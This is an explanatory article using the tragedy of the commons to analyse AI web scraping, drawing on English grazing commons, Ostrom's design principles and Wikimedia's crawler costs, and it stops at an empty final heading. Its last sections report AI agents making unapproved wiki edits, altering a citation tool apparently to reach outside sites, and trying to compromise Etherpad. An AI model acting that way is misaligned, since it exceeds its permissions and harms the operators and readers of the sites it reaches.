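# The tragedy of the commons as a model for AI-generated content and web scraping, and the case for community limits on crawlers

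## How the tragedy of the commons is applied to the web

The tragedy of the commons is the argument that people who share a resource will ruin it, because each person who uses a little more keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage. The standard example is a pasture where herders graze too many cattle. Social scientists have used the argument to explain the collapse of fisheries and the clearing of forests, and since 2023 a number of writers have applied it to the web. They compare the herders to AI companies, which use programs to copy web pages in bulk (scraping) and train their models on the copies. Some of these writers also argue that the web is being polluted, because people now use the models to fill it with low-quality text and images.

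### Hardin's argument

The biologist Garrett Hardin named the argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which argued that no advance in farming or technology would remove the need to limit human births. He took the example of a shared pasture from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd.

Hardin describes a pasture open to everyone, where each herder keeps as many cattle as possible. For centuries this may do no harm, because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can carry. Once those checks weaken, each herder considers adding one more animal. The owner keeps all the proceeds from its sale, so Hardin put the gain at nearly +1. The extra grazing harms every herd on the pasture, so the owner's share of the loss is only a fraction of –1. The herder therefore adds the animal and then faces the same choice again, as does every other herder.

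Suppose ten herders share the land, and an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but lowers the total value of all the herds by 3. (Hardin's own figures imply a total loss of 1, which would leave the group about even; a larger loss makes the problem clearer.) The herders split the loss equally, at 0.3 each, so the owner gains 1 – 0.3 = 0.7 while the group loses 3 – 1 = 2. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 10 × 0.3 = 3, ending up 2 worse off than if nobody had. A herder who alone holds back loses 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. Each herder therefore does better by adding an animal, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

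If the extra animal did less than 1 unit of damage to the herds in total, adding it would benefit the group. If it did more than 10, the owner's own tenth of the damage would exceed the gain, and even a selfish herder would stop. So the argument works only if the loss is larger than the user's gain and falls mostly on other people. Anyone who applies it to a new resource has to show such a loss.

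Hardin did not think appeals to conscience would help, since they leave the shared resource to people who ignore them. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", modeled on the parking meter, which lets anyone park but makes a long stay expensive. In the herding example, any charge above 0.7 per extra animal is enough to make the herder decide against adding one.

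### Commons, open access and rival goods

Hardin described a pasture "open to all", and Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, objected that he wrote as if every jointly owned pasture were like this. Elinor Ostrom was a political scientist who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation for generations, and drew from them a set of principles for lasting institutions. She and Charlotte Hess distinguish open access, where nobody has the right to keep anyone else out, from a commons, where a defined group of members holds rights in the resource and can exclude outsiders. English commoners, for instance, limited grazing and fined people who exceeded the limit.

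The confusion did practical harm. Many developing countries nationalised forests and grazing land that villagers had been managing, then lacked the staff to guard them, so land that once had rules became open to anyone. Thirty years after the essay, Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, called the omission of the word "unmanaged" his weightiest mistake in the essay.

The web contains both open-access and community-managed resources. Any person or program can read a public Wikipedia article, which is close to open access. But Wikipedia's editors have rules for writing articles, and they can shut out people who break them.

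A second distinction concerns the resource itself. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and they also ask how hard it is to keep people out. A doughnut is rival and easy to withhold from someone who has not paid, while a sunset is neither. Irrigation systems and fishing grounds are rival and hard to close off. Such goods are called common-pool resources, and Hardin's calculation was meant only for them. The owner of a common-pool resource can be a government, a village, a company or nobody.

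The tragedy of the commons fits information only in part. Hess and Ostrom divide information into ideas, artifacts (such as books, web pages and computer files) and the facilities that store and deliver them, such as libraries and networks. Using an idea does not use it up. Only one person at a time can read a printed book. Many people can use a digital file at once, although the facilities that store and deliver it have limited capacity.

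After a thousand programs have copied a web page, the complete page is still on its server for the next reader, whereas the grass a cow eats is gone until it grows back. But each request for a copy leaves the server with less processor time and bandwidth for other requests, and whoever runs the server pays the bill.

### What crawlers do

A crawler is a program that copies web pages. It starts from a list of addresses, requests and stores each page, and adds the links it finds to the list. AI companies run crawlers for three main purposes. Some gather text for a training corpus, the body of data from which a model learns. Others build the index from which a search service picks its results. A third kind fetches a page when someone asks a chatbot a question that the page may answer.

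OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for users' requests. A site's owner can allow the search crawler and disallow the training crawler in robots.txt, a file that gives crawlers instructions but does not block them. OpenAI warns that these instructions may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person triggers its requests. Anthropic divides its three robots the same way. Google's main crawler does not separate search from AI, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. They write for Cloudflare, which has an unusually wide view of crawling because it handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Cloudflare also sells site owners tools against crawlers, so it has a commercial interest. By their count, 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025, and crawlers with mixed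 purposes made up more than 36%.

The benefit to a site depends partly on why it is crawled. A search index can send readers back to the page, but a copy made for training normally brings no visitors. When a chatbot fetches a page for a user, it may link to the page under its answer, though the user may not follow the link.

### Taking, polluting and contributing too little

A shared resource can decline in three ways, and writers who apply the tragedy of the commons to the web do not always distinguish them.

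Hardin's overgrazing has a parallel on the web, where people can overuse server capacity and human attention, both of which are limited. A volunteer who reviews submissions to a software project has only so many hours, and text that takes seconds to generate can use them up. Better text may not help, because the volunteer still has to read it. Heavy crawling is also a form of overuse, but Hardin's herder bears a tenth of the damage, while a company that crawls someone else's site pays none of the server bill. The company therefore has an even stronger incentive to overuse the site, and less reason to join the people affected in agreeing on a limit.

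People can also damage a commons by putting harmful things into it. Hardin treated pollution as the same problem in reverse. A factory discharges its waste because its share of the resulting harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste first. His examples included sewage, fumes and "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs", the last of which resembles the complaint about AI-generated pages. He thought that a pasture could be fenced and owned, but that air and water could not readily be fenced, so preventing pollution required laws or taxes that made it cheaper to clean up waste than to discharge it. AI-generated content is pollution in this sense when it makes search results, reference works or training corpora worse. A sound AI-written page does no such harm, so counting AI-written pages does not measure the damage.

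Finally, people can contribute too little. Hardin's pasture doesn't have this problem, because grass grows without anyone's help, but encyclopaedia articles and forum answers exist only if people write them. Those writers need a reason, such as readers, credit or income, and scraping can weaken it if people get their answers from a chatbot and stop visiting the source. This loss has little to do with the number of requests, because a company can copy a page once and use it to answer millions of questions. A limit on crawling that relieves the server may therefore do nothing for the supply of new pages.

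### Who brought the model to AI

In March 2023, Huang and Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project published an early application to generative AI, *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*. They argued that models depend on freely available material, such as wikis, public code and discussion forums, and may degrade it. They use the textbook definition of a commons, a resource that is rival and hard to close off, but also call digital goods non-rivalrous. This inconsistency does little damage to their case because the harms they list are forms of pollution and under-contribution rather than depletion. They feared that models would produce material of unknown quality faster than people can write, that online content would grow more uniform, and that people would stop visiting and adding to the sites that supplied the data. To address these harms, they proposed that AI companies disclose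 their training data, fund independent monitoring and give high-quality data back.

The overgrazing metaphor reached a wide public in September 2023, when the journalist Julia Angwin wrote in a *New York Times* opinion essay, *The internet is about to get much worse*, that "rapacious tech companies" were overgrazing places such as Wikipedia and Reddit (Angwin, 2023). Her leading example is Greg Marston, a British voice actor who recorded a session for IBM in 2003 and later came across an AI clone of his voice on the Wimbledon website. The clone left the original recording intact, but Marston estimated that he had lost work because it competed with him. Although Angwin used the language of overgrazing, the harm she feared was that people without protection from such uses would see no point in creating anything in public.

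Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, applied the pollution half of Hardin's essay to AI-generated content. In *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI*, published in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective in early 2024, he quoted Hardin's passage on waste and gave as examples the fake "workbooks" for sale beside his own book on Amazon and incoherent AI-made videos for toddlers. He followed it in March with a *New York Times* essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) reprinted. Both pieces call for a "Clean Internet Act" modeled on the Clean Air Act, but they differ on whether anyone could enforce it. Hoel dismissed the detection of AI output as unreliable in the newsletter, but in the newspaper essay he wanted a law to force companies to build hard-to-remove watermarks into their output, and pointed to researchers who had detected AI-written peer reviews with surprising accuracy.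 He cited a jump of almost 3,400% in the use of the word "meticulous" in reviews at one AI conference, which is good evidence that reviewers were using chatbots but weaker evidence that their reviews had become worse.

Later writers have tended to treat these problems separately. In *It's the End of the Web as We Know It*, published in The Atlantic, Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier focused on supply, warning that AI would cut writers and artists off from their audiences. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) credits Hoel with the commons comparison and discusses it under "content pollution". It separately covers the "paradox of reuse", in which a search service shows a site's content so fully that it stops sending the site visitors. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana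 and colleagues, 2025) also raises separate questions about undersupply, synthetic content and the cost of serving crawlers, though it too describes the conduct of AI developers as reminiscent of the tragedy of the commons.

The application to software may be the closest to Hardin's original. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes a developer who submits barely checked AI-generated code and gets credit for a finished task, while a reviewer, often a volunteer, spends time checking it. Reviewers' hours are rival, and the burden falls on people other than the developer. The developer also depends on those reviewers in the long run, as the herder depends on the grass. The comparison is looser for the other things the paper counts as part of the software commons, such as trust between collaborators and the training of future programmers, because nobody uses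 these up unit by unit.

Applying the model to a particular website, forum or corpus raises two questions. The first is whether using the resource depletes it and harms others more than it benefits the user, as overgrazing does. The second is whether the people who maintain the resource could limit its use and punish those who break the limit, even when the heaviest users are companies that never joined the community.

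## Limits, fines and enclosure agreements on English commons

The records of English commoners who limited grazing and fined offenders are some of the best evidence on whether the users of a resource can protect it themselves. Enclosure agreements, which are easily confused with these limits, were contracts to stop sharing the land and divide it.

### How tenants governed a pasture

Common land had an owner, usually the lord of the manor, who was the landlord of a local estate. Commoners, mostly tenants of nearby farms and cottages, held rights over the land, such as grazing cattle, cutting turf for fuel or gathering wood. These rights usually went with the farm or cottage. Most common land in medieval and early modern England came under the rules of a manor or estate, according to *Managing Communal Resources* (2022), a chapter in a history of British commons, and patterns of use could differ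 within a few miles.

The most direct limit was the stint, a fixed number of animals for each commoner. According to the University of Nottingham's *Grazing, pasture and common land*, villagers at Laxton in Nottinghamshire had introduced stints by 1635, after a growing population had ploughed up much of the rough grazing. Other commons had no fixed number, and a farmer could graze as many animals as the farm could keep through the winter, a rule lawyers called levancy and couchancy. In Cumbria, the commons of Wasdalehead had stints, while those of neighbouring Eskdale and Miterdale never did.

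Villages also controlled when cattle could graze. After the harvest, cattle could feed on the stubble in the open fields, but only once everyone had cleared the corn and someone had announced the date, sometimes in church. Some villages restricted grazing by outsiders' cattle, because a commoner with grazing to spare could take them in for money. The inhabitants of Thorpe-in-Balne in Yorkshire banned this on their marsh, and tenants at Newton Longville in Buckinghamshire had to offer grazing rights to neighbours before letting them to anyone else.

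Officers called reeves, haywards or pinders, often elected by the tenants, watched the animals. They could drive a stray into the village pound and hold it until its owner paid.

The officers had the backing of the manor court, which met about twice a year. A jury of established tenants wrote the bylaws, set a penalty for each, and reported and fined the people who broke them. *Statute and Local Custom* (Winchester, 2008) describes these bylaws as central to how the courts managed common land. In 1734 a speaker told the jury at Dringhouses, near York, that such courts "bring Justice to your own Doors with so little trouble or expence".

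### What the courts punished

Historians long assumed that manor courts decayed after about 1600. In *Governing England through the Manor Courts, 1550-1850*, Waddell (2012) tested that view by counting 6,529 entries by subject in the records of 452 sessions at 113 manors. Of these manors, 77 were in Yorkshire and the other 36 were spread over 26 counties. He calls the entries offences, although they include bylaws and orders as well as reports of offenders and fines.

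Roads, drains and fences made up about 42% of the entries. Crops and livestock, including grazing on the commons, made up 26%, or nearly four entries a session, and fuel, timber and other wild resources another 10%. Violence and disorder made up only 3%. Agricultural entries held steady at about four a session until 1750, then fell to 2.8 as acts of Parliament enclosed more of the land that the courts had regulated. In a few places the system lasted much longer. In 1907 the tenants of Acaster Malbis in Yorkshire were still using their manor to keep outsiders off the common meadows and to set a stint, or grazing limit, based on each tenant's acreage.

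The clearest case of enforcement against overgrazing comes from the market town of Northallerton, where jurors imposed dozens of fines in the 1630s for exceeding the stint or grazing without a right. Waddell doesn't give the amounts, but his other examples indicate the scale. A man at Colton paid 6s 8d, a third of a pound, for drawing his servant's blood in 1628. In 1752 the jurors of West Tanfield fined a tenant ten shillings for lodging vagabonds. At Riccall, anyone who built a house on a new site faced a penalty of 39s 11d, a penny short of two pounds, which Waddell calls a huge sum. Rules like Riccall's kept out poor newcomers, so the established tenants who sat on juries were protecting their own position as well as the village's land.

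Some people resisted. Several Yorkshire manors punished tenants for contempt, for "abusing the Jurey" or for insulting a bylaw.

Waddell warns that the numbers need care. Nobody can count the offences that went unreported, so a rise in fines may mean more cheating or more vigilance. Records survived partly by luck, and were more likely to survive where an institution such as a college owned the manor. Many lists give bylaws without showing whether anyone enforced them, while others give offenders but not the rules. Outside Yorkshire, the sample is too small to represent the country. Court rolls also record what people did about overgrazing but do not measure the grass, which matters for the argument with Hardin. They prove that villagers made and enforced limits over three centuries, but not that the limits were low enough.

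### From stints to property

Winchester and Straughton (2010) argue in *Stints and sustainability*, a study of stock limits on English commons from about 1600 to 2006, that pressure on the grass was only one reason for stints. Villagers at Laxton adopted them when grazing ran short, but some stints in the northern hills began as paid grazing on private forest land, where the landowner sold places for a set number of animals.

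Stinting also made grazing rights easier to separate from the land. A right to graze as many animals as the farm could winter had no meaning without the farm, but the holder of a right to graze ten sheep could sell or let it to someone with no land in the village. The right became something closer to a share in a company. This made the pasture easier to manage, but it broke the link between the common and the people who farmed beside it.

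Stinting probably also made a pasture easier to divide, since a commoner with a tenth of the stints had an obvious claim to a tenth of the land. Around Ingleborough in the Yorkshire Dales, people who shared stinted pastures agreed to split most of them into private fields, probably in the 18th century.

### Enclosure agreements

An enclosure agreement in the strict sense was a contract among the lord, the other landowners and the commoners to give up their shared rights in exchange for separate plots. Surveyors or arbitrators measured and valued the land, then allotted each party a plot in proportion to what it had held. The parties wrote the terms into a deed, and often signed bonds in which each promised to pay a large sum if he broke the agreement.

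Some parties to enclosure agreements had a court confirm them. One party would sue the others over a dispute they had already settled, in Chancery, which could order people to keep their promises. The judge then issued a decree on the agreed terms. This put the division of the land on the court's records, and any party to the suit who later defied the decree risked prison for contempt. But a decree did not bind people whom the parties had left out, and a single owner could hold up an agreement by refusing to join it. An act of Parliament could overcome both problems, which helps explain why parliamentary enclosure spread so widely after 1750.

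Manor courts fined men for putting too many sheep on the shared pasture, while enclosure bonds made them pay if they refused to let the sharing end.

Most of the people who lost out from enclosure had weak legal claims. Cottagers who had grazed a cow or gathered fuel by habit had no legal right to exchange for land, and usually received nothing. Those with a small right got a small plot, which they had to fence at their own expense, and some sold it. Fairlie (2009), in *A Short History of Enclosure in Britain*, argues that enclosure in all its forms deprived most of the British people of access to farmland.

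### The Inclosure Act 1773

Most of the *Inclosure Act 1773* sets out how people who farm together can make binding rules, though encyclopaedias tend to present it as a law that enabled enclosure and removed commoners' access. Its long title describes an act "for the better Cultivation, Improvement, and Regulation" of common fields, wastes and pastures. The clause on enclosure only preserves landowners' existing rights to fence their own land.

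Under the Act, a third of the farmers in a parish's open fields could call a meeting by fixing a notice to the church door three weeks ahead. Three-quarters of the farmers, "in number and value", could then adopt rules for everyone if the landowners and the owner of the tithes consented. The rules lapsed after six years or two rounds of the crop rotation. Each May the farmers elected a field reeve to see that people followed them. Three-quarters of those at a meeting could also limit the number of cattle each farmer turned out on the fields, in proportion to the existing stints.

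Under the double majority, a rule in a parish with twenty farmers needed the agreement of fifteen, who together had to hold three-quarters of the land by value. Six smallholders could therefore block a rule, but so could one large farmer with 30% of the land by value, so the heaviest users of the fields had the best chance of a veto.

Cottagers with common rights but no land in the fields kept those rights unless they agreed in writing to compensation or a limit. On stinted pastures that stayed open all year, two-thirds of the commoners could close the land for part of the year with the lord's consent, and anyone who refused received a separate portion to graze.

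The Act set no fixed fine for breaking the rules. A farmer who had suffered a loss could sue the offender for damages in the royal courts at Westminster. In the previous section's example of ten herders, the herd as a whole loses 3 when one extra animal is added, but each of the other nine herders loses only 0.3, so none of them would have had much reason to pay for a lawsuit in London. A manor court avoided this problem because its jury acted for everyone, close to home and at little cost.

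### Dartmoor and the commons councils

Dartmoor, in Devon, has about 36,000 hectares of common land and is a well-documented case of limits that failed. The landowners' reeves had checked abuses of common rights there since medieval times, but by the middle of the 20th century the system was under strain. The High Court judgment *Wild Justice v Dartmoor Commoners' Council* (Mould, 2026) describes overgrazing in some places, undergrazing in others and widespread abuse of grazing rights.

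Subsidies then made things worse. After the United Kingdom joined the European Economic Community in the 1970s, farmers could claim payments for each sheep and later for each cow. An official review in 2023, which Mould quotes, called the result "a version of the 'tragedy of the commons'", in which each grazier responded sensibly to the payments and the moor deteriorated. In the ten-herder example, an outside payment of 0.5 per animal would raise the owner's net gain from 0.7 to 1.2, so a fine of 1 that used to be enough would no longer deter the herders, even if they were no greedier than before.

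Parliament created the Dartmoor Commoners' Council in 1985 to regulate grazing on the Dartmoor commons. The council appoints reeves and keeps a register of who grazes which animals and how each owner's stock is marked. Breaking its regulations is an offence. The council can also issue a limitation notice that caps the number of animals on a particular common, as long as it reduces all similar rights proportionally and leaves each commoner at least two animals. A commoner who objects can take the matter to an arbitrator.

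Wild Justice, a conservation group, sued the council for not using these powers. By 2023 the government's conservation agency rated only 6.6% of the area of six protected sites on Dartmoor as in good condition, though it thought almost half was recovering. Solicitors Journal's *Wild Justice v Dartmoor Commoners' Council* reports that the judge held that the council had discretion over whether to issue a notice, and that the group had not identified a particular common where the evidence called for one. But he also found that the council had broken its duty to assess how many animals the moor could carry, because it had relied on its members' personal knowledge. A proper assessment had to cover the registered rights, the number of animals actually grazing, seasonal changes and the condition of the land.

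The registered rights alone do not restrain grazing, because they cover about 145,000 sheep and 33,000 cattle, far more than graze the moor in practice. Fewer than a fifth of the roughly 850 registered commoners use their rights.

Elsewhere, upland commons had also suffered from overgrazing, while some lowland commons had too few animals, according to History & Policy (2011). Parliament's answer for England and Wales was the *Commons Act 2006*, under which ministers can set up a commons council for one common or a group of them. The government can give a council power to:

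- make rules on how many animals people graze, and when
- keep a grazing register
- remove animals that have no right to be there, sell them and charge the owner for the cost

The council can also collect fees from graziers. If ministers have approved a rule and the rule makes breaking it an offence, an offender faces a fine of up to £2,500, and up to £100 for each further day after conviction. The council can instead ask a county court to order someone to comply, and the official notes to the *Commons Act 2006* recommend this where a fine would probably have no effect.

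A council's rules bind every holder of common rights, including those who voted against having one, according to the Foundation for Common Land's *Statutory Models of Governance*. A minority therefore can't opt out, but creating a council still requires support. In Cumbria, a pilot scheme in 2010 and 2011 consulted about 800 graziers, other rights holders and owners. According to the Foundation's *commons councils*, only 47% returned their ballots and 73% of those voted yes, so about a third of those entitled to vote supported the plan. The first council under the Act, for Brendon Commons on Exmoor, was due to start work in April 2014, nearly eight years after the Act passed, according to the Open Spaces Society's *Brendon Commons to have the first commons council*.

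### Ostrom's principles and the wintering rule

Elinor Ostrom looked for specific rules that successful commons share and found none. Long-lasting fisheries, forests and pastures had quite different rules about who could take what, but they shared more general features, which she set out as eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She returned to these principles in a chapter, *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (2009).

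| Principle | Meaning | Example from a common pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know where the resource ends and who may use it | Thorpe-in-Balne kept strangers' cattle off its marsh |
| Fit with local conditions | Shares suit the resource and match what each user puts in | Acaster Malbis set stints by acreage |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Tenants on manor juries wrote the bylaws |
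| Monitoring | Those who check on use are users, or answer to them | Farmers elected field reeves under the 1773 Act |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is, and on its context | Manor fines ranged from a few shillings to about two pounds |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes cheaply and nearby | The manor court met locally |
| Right to organise | Government accepts that users may make rules | The 2006 Act gives councils' rules legal force |
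| Nested enterprises | Small groups work inside larger ones | Dartmoor's local associations work alongside one council |

Graduated sanctions are the least obvious of the eight principles. A first offender pays little, and the penalty rises for repeated or serious breaches. On Hardin's assumptions this looks like a mistake, because a token fine would invite cheating. If an extra animal brings its owner 0.7 and the reeve catches one offender in five, a purely selfish herder will stop only when the fine exceeds 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5.

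Ostrom argues that most users will keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it too. A small fine shows the offender that people are watching, and it reassures everyone else. It is also lenient towards a family that broke the rule in a desperate year and might turn against the whole arrangement if the fine ruined them. Heavy penalties are for those who keep breaking the rule. This reasoning depends on users meeting again and caring what their neighbours think, so it applies less well to strangers.

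The best-known example of a simple limit is the wintering rule in Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. According to the teaching handout *Elinor Ostrom and case studies*, nobody could graze more cows on the communal meadow than they could care for over the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied the village in *Balancing on an Alp* (1981), which Haller et al. credit with a major influence on the debate around Ostrom's work.

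The rule closely resembles English levancy and couchancy and works for the same reasons. A family's barn and hay limited how many animals it could graze, and both were hard to hide from neighbours or expand quickly. The rule also stopped a rich villager from buying a herd in spring, fattening it on the shared grass and selling it in autumn. An official could fine those who exceeded their quota and kept half of the money, which gave him a reason to check.

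Ostrom drew her principles largely from institutions that had lasted, so the principles might describe those institutions without explaining why they lasted. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás checked the principles against 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found good support, but proposed rewording several. Kerner finds the principles useful but insufficient for England, since social, commercial and cultural factors also determined which commons survived.

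### The historians' reply to Hardin

Fairlie argues that the history of English enclosure has little to do with Hardin's theory, which he thinks free-market writers adopted to discredit common property. The manor records support him on the history. Tenants at Northallerton faced the temptation Hardin described, and a jury fined those who gave in. The disappearance of most commons does not prove that sharing had failed, because owners could gain from enclosing even a well-run pasture if separate fields brought a higher rent.

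Hardin eventually accepted much of this, and in 1994 he titled a short paper *The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons*. With the word "unmanaged", his argument becomes that users will ruin the resource if nothing restrains them. Historians accept this, and the example of Dartmoor under the subsidies supports it. How often users can provide that restraint themselves is still disputed. The "mutual coercion" that Hardin recommended fairly describes what a manor jury did.

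### Five conditions for penalties

The list below is this reference's own summary of what the cases above suggest a community needs before it can punish overuse. It is narrower than Ostrom's list because it covers only whether a penalty can work, not whether the limit is fair or low enough to protect the resource.

1. **Known users.** Somebody must be able to list the people with a right to use the resource, as a manor did with its tenants and as Dartmoor's register does by name and address. Otherwise no one can tell an excessive user from an intruder.

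2. **Countable use.** A reeve could count sheep, and at Törbel the winter herd was a ready measure. The total must also bear some relation to what the resource can stand, which is where the Dartmoor council fell short.

3. **Identifiable offenders.** An extra cow on the hill is no use as evidence unless someone can say whose it is. Commoners solved this by marking their animals, and the Dartmoor council must by law require permanent marks.

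4. **A penalty that reaches the offender.** The pound worked well because the offender's property was already within the officer's grasp. Fines worked on people who lived in the village and would be there at the next court. The penalty must also outweigh the gain, allowing for the chance of escaping detection, or else matter to the offender for other reasons, such as reputation.

5. **An authority that users accept or the law backs.** Jurors had both kinds of support, since they were the offenders' neighbours and sat in a recognised court. The 1773 Act gave rules legal force but left each injured farmer to bring his own lawsuit. A modern commons council can prosecute in its own name, even against a grazier who never wanted it to exist.

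## Crawler traffic on Wikimedia's servers

The Wikimedia Foundation is a nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and its sister projects, including Wikimedia Commons, a library of free images and videos, and Wikidata, a database of facts that programs can search. Volunteers supply the content and donors pay for the servers. The capacity of those servers is a common-pool resource because it is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and because the Foundation can hardly restrict access when it exists to let everyone read for free.

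### Why a crawler can cost more than a reader

*Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides by Foundation managers Petrillo and Müller, reports that Wikimedia's sites receive about 25 billion page views a month. Two main data centres in the United States hold all the content. Five regional centres keep temporary copies, called caches, of pages that people nearby have recently requested. If the nearest centre has no copy of a page, the request goes to a main data centre, which sends the page back, and the regional centre keeps a copy for later requests.

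Readers tend to want the same pages. If a thousand people in one region open the article on a politician who has just died, the first request may go to a main data centre while a regional cache answers the other 999. A few more requests reach the data centre because each edit makes the cached copy out of date. A crawler that fetches a thousand obscure articles once each sends the same number of requests, but nearly all of them may have to go to the main data centre.

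At a developers' meeting in May 2025, Foundation engineers discussed storing every page in every regional centre as a remedy. They thought the cost would probably be too high, though nobody had calculated it. The raw text alone takes up about 500 gigabytes, and finished pages are larger. Old versions of articles and small variations in a web address each need a separate copy, and edits keep making the copies stale. The meeting notes are on Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker, under the title *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*.

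Crawlers also use up the spare capacity that the sites need for sudden surges in traffic. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which was manageable. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the sites normally absorb such surges, but programs collecting images from Commons had already raised everyday traffic.

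### What the Foundation measured

Most accounts of the problem repeat figures from a post by Mueller and her colleagues at the Foundation. They reported that the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia files (the amount of data sent per second) had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. Later accounts, including the Foundation's own, often shorten this to a 50% rise in "bandwidth", which wrongly suggests that the figure covers everything Wikimedia sends.

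They also reported that bots produced at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that the caches could not answer, but only about 35% of page views. These shares suggest that a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to need a main data centre (0.65 ÷ 0.35 for bots, against 0.35 ÷ 0.65 for people). The comparison is rough because one page view can involve several requests.

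The post does not estimate the traffic's cost or break it down by company. It attributes most of the growth to scrapers that collect training data for language models "and other use cases", without separating the two. The 65% figure also covers only one point in time. Search engines and researchers were crawling Wikipedia long before chatbots, so some of that expensive traffic would exist without AI companies.

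On the other hand, the estimate of bots' share of page views may be too low. The Foundation noticed unusually high readership in May and June 2025, much of it from Brazil. According to Heise's news report *Wikipedia*, the Foundation updated its detection system and then attributed much of the extra traffic to bots built to look like human visitors.

HaeB, a volunteer who works on Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, replied that the Foundation was partly to blame. Anyone who wants Wikipedia's text can download it in a few large files, called dumps, which strain the servers far less than millions of separate requests. But the Foundation had published no such files for the images on Commons in more than a decade, so even a company willing to behave well had no approved way to get the whole collection. Mueller answered that scrapers also took text available in dumps, probably because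 their operators preferred a tool that worked on any website.

Her answer bears on whether the loss exceeds the user's gain, as Hardin's model requires. A company that scrapes text it could have downloaded in bulk saves a little programming, while the Foundation pays for millions of needless requests, so the loss very probably exceeds the gain. This is less certain for images, since scraping gave the company something it could not easily get otherwise.

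Overgrazed land may need years to grow back, but a server is free again as soon as the requests stop, and the Wikimedia Foundation can buy more servers if donors give enough. The usual damage from crawlers is therefore a larger bill and less engineering time for other work, though pages slow down or the site goes offline when traffic exceeds capacity.

The Foundation has not published a newer bandwidth figure than the 50%, which it was still citing in October 2026. Its draft plan for 2026–27, announced in April (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026), describes "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" and treats them as lasting. The plan also notes a fall in page views, so human readers, who may become donors or editors, make up a shrinking share of the traffic that donations pay for. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) likewise calls the constant flow of bot requests a structural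 problem, unlike short spikes, which Wikipedia handles easily.

### The outage of May 2026

The Wikidata Query Service lets anyone search Wikidata with detailed questions, such as which cities of over a million people have a female mayor. Answering some of these questions takes far more computing than loading an article.

On 7 May 2026 a group of scrapers began to overload the service. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' record of the following days, shows how the trouble spread at one of the two main data centres. Many users' queries timed out. The mechanism that slows incoming requests when the database is overloaded also slowed the program that feeds in new edits from Wikidata, so the answers became out of date. Once the delay grew long enough, a safeguard began to restrict requests to Wikidata itself, which meant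 that heavy reading of one service was obstructing another. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites Wikimedia's incident report, half of outside queries timed out and six servers held data more than 20 hours old.

The engineers limited the heaviest users on Friday 8 May, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had identified those users from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects, and the sample had missed one scraper. On Monday they found it in the query service's own logs and blocked requests that matched its pattern, and the number of timeouts returned to normal.

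Sampling could miss a scraper that sends 10,000 very slow queries in a day, because it would leave only about 78 entries in such a sample. Wikimedia's 25 billion monthly page views alone leave about 6.5 million a day. The sample is good for finding a user who sends many requests, but a user who sends relatively few resource-intensive ones can also make this service fail.

The engineers did not name a company in their record. On 5 October 2026 the Foundation published a statement, *OpenAI rogue agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, after reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into other websites. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing and running code by themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The Foundation believed that OpenAI's agents had sent "millions of automated requests" to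 its public interfaces, crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and Commons, and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. This traffic "may have contributed" to the partial outage in May.

The Foundation also found edits that nobody had approved. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, where general readers would not see them. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation thought was an attempt to fetch data from other websites through it. Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had breached its systems or data.

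OpenAI told Reuters that it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), which carried the agency's report. The available evidence does not support the report's suggestion that the agents seemed to have triggered the disruption, which went further than the Foundation's wording. Several scrapers were active, the service's own throttling made the disruption worse, and the Foundation has not stated how many of the queries during the outage came from OpenAI. The episode is strong evidence that automated reading can take a service away from other people, though it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI was to blame.

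The case also differs from Hardin's story, in which the herder weighs the gain before deciding to add an animal. OpenAI has described its agents as behaving "unpredictably", and it may not have known that they were on Wikimedia's servers. The agents are more like stray cows, which a pinder could impound without proving that their owner was greedy.

### The rules for bots

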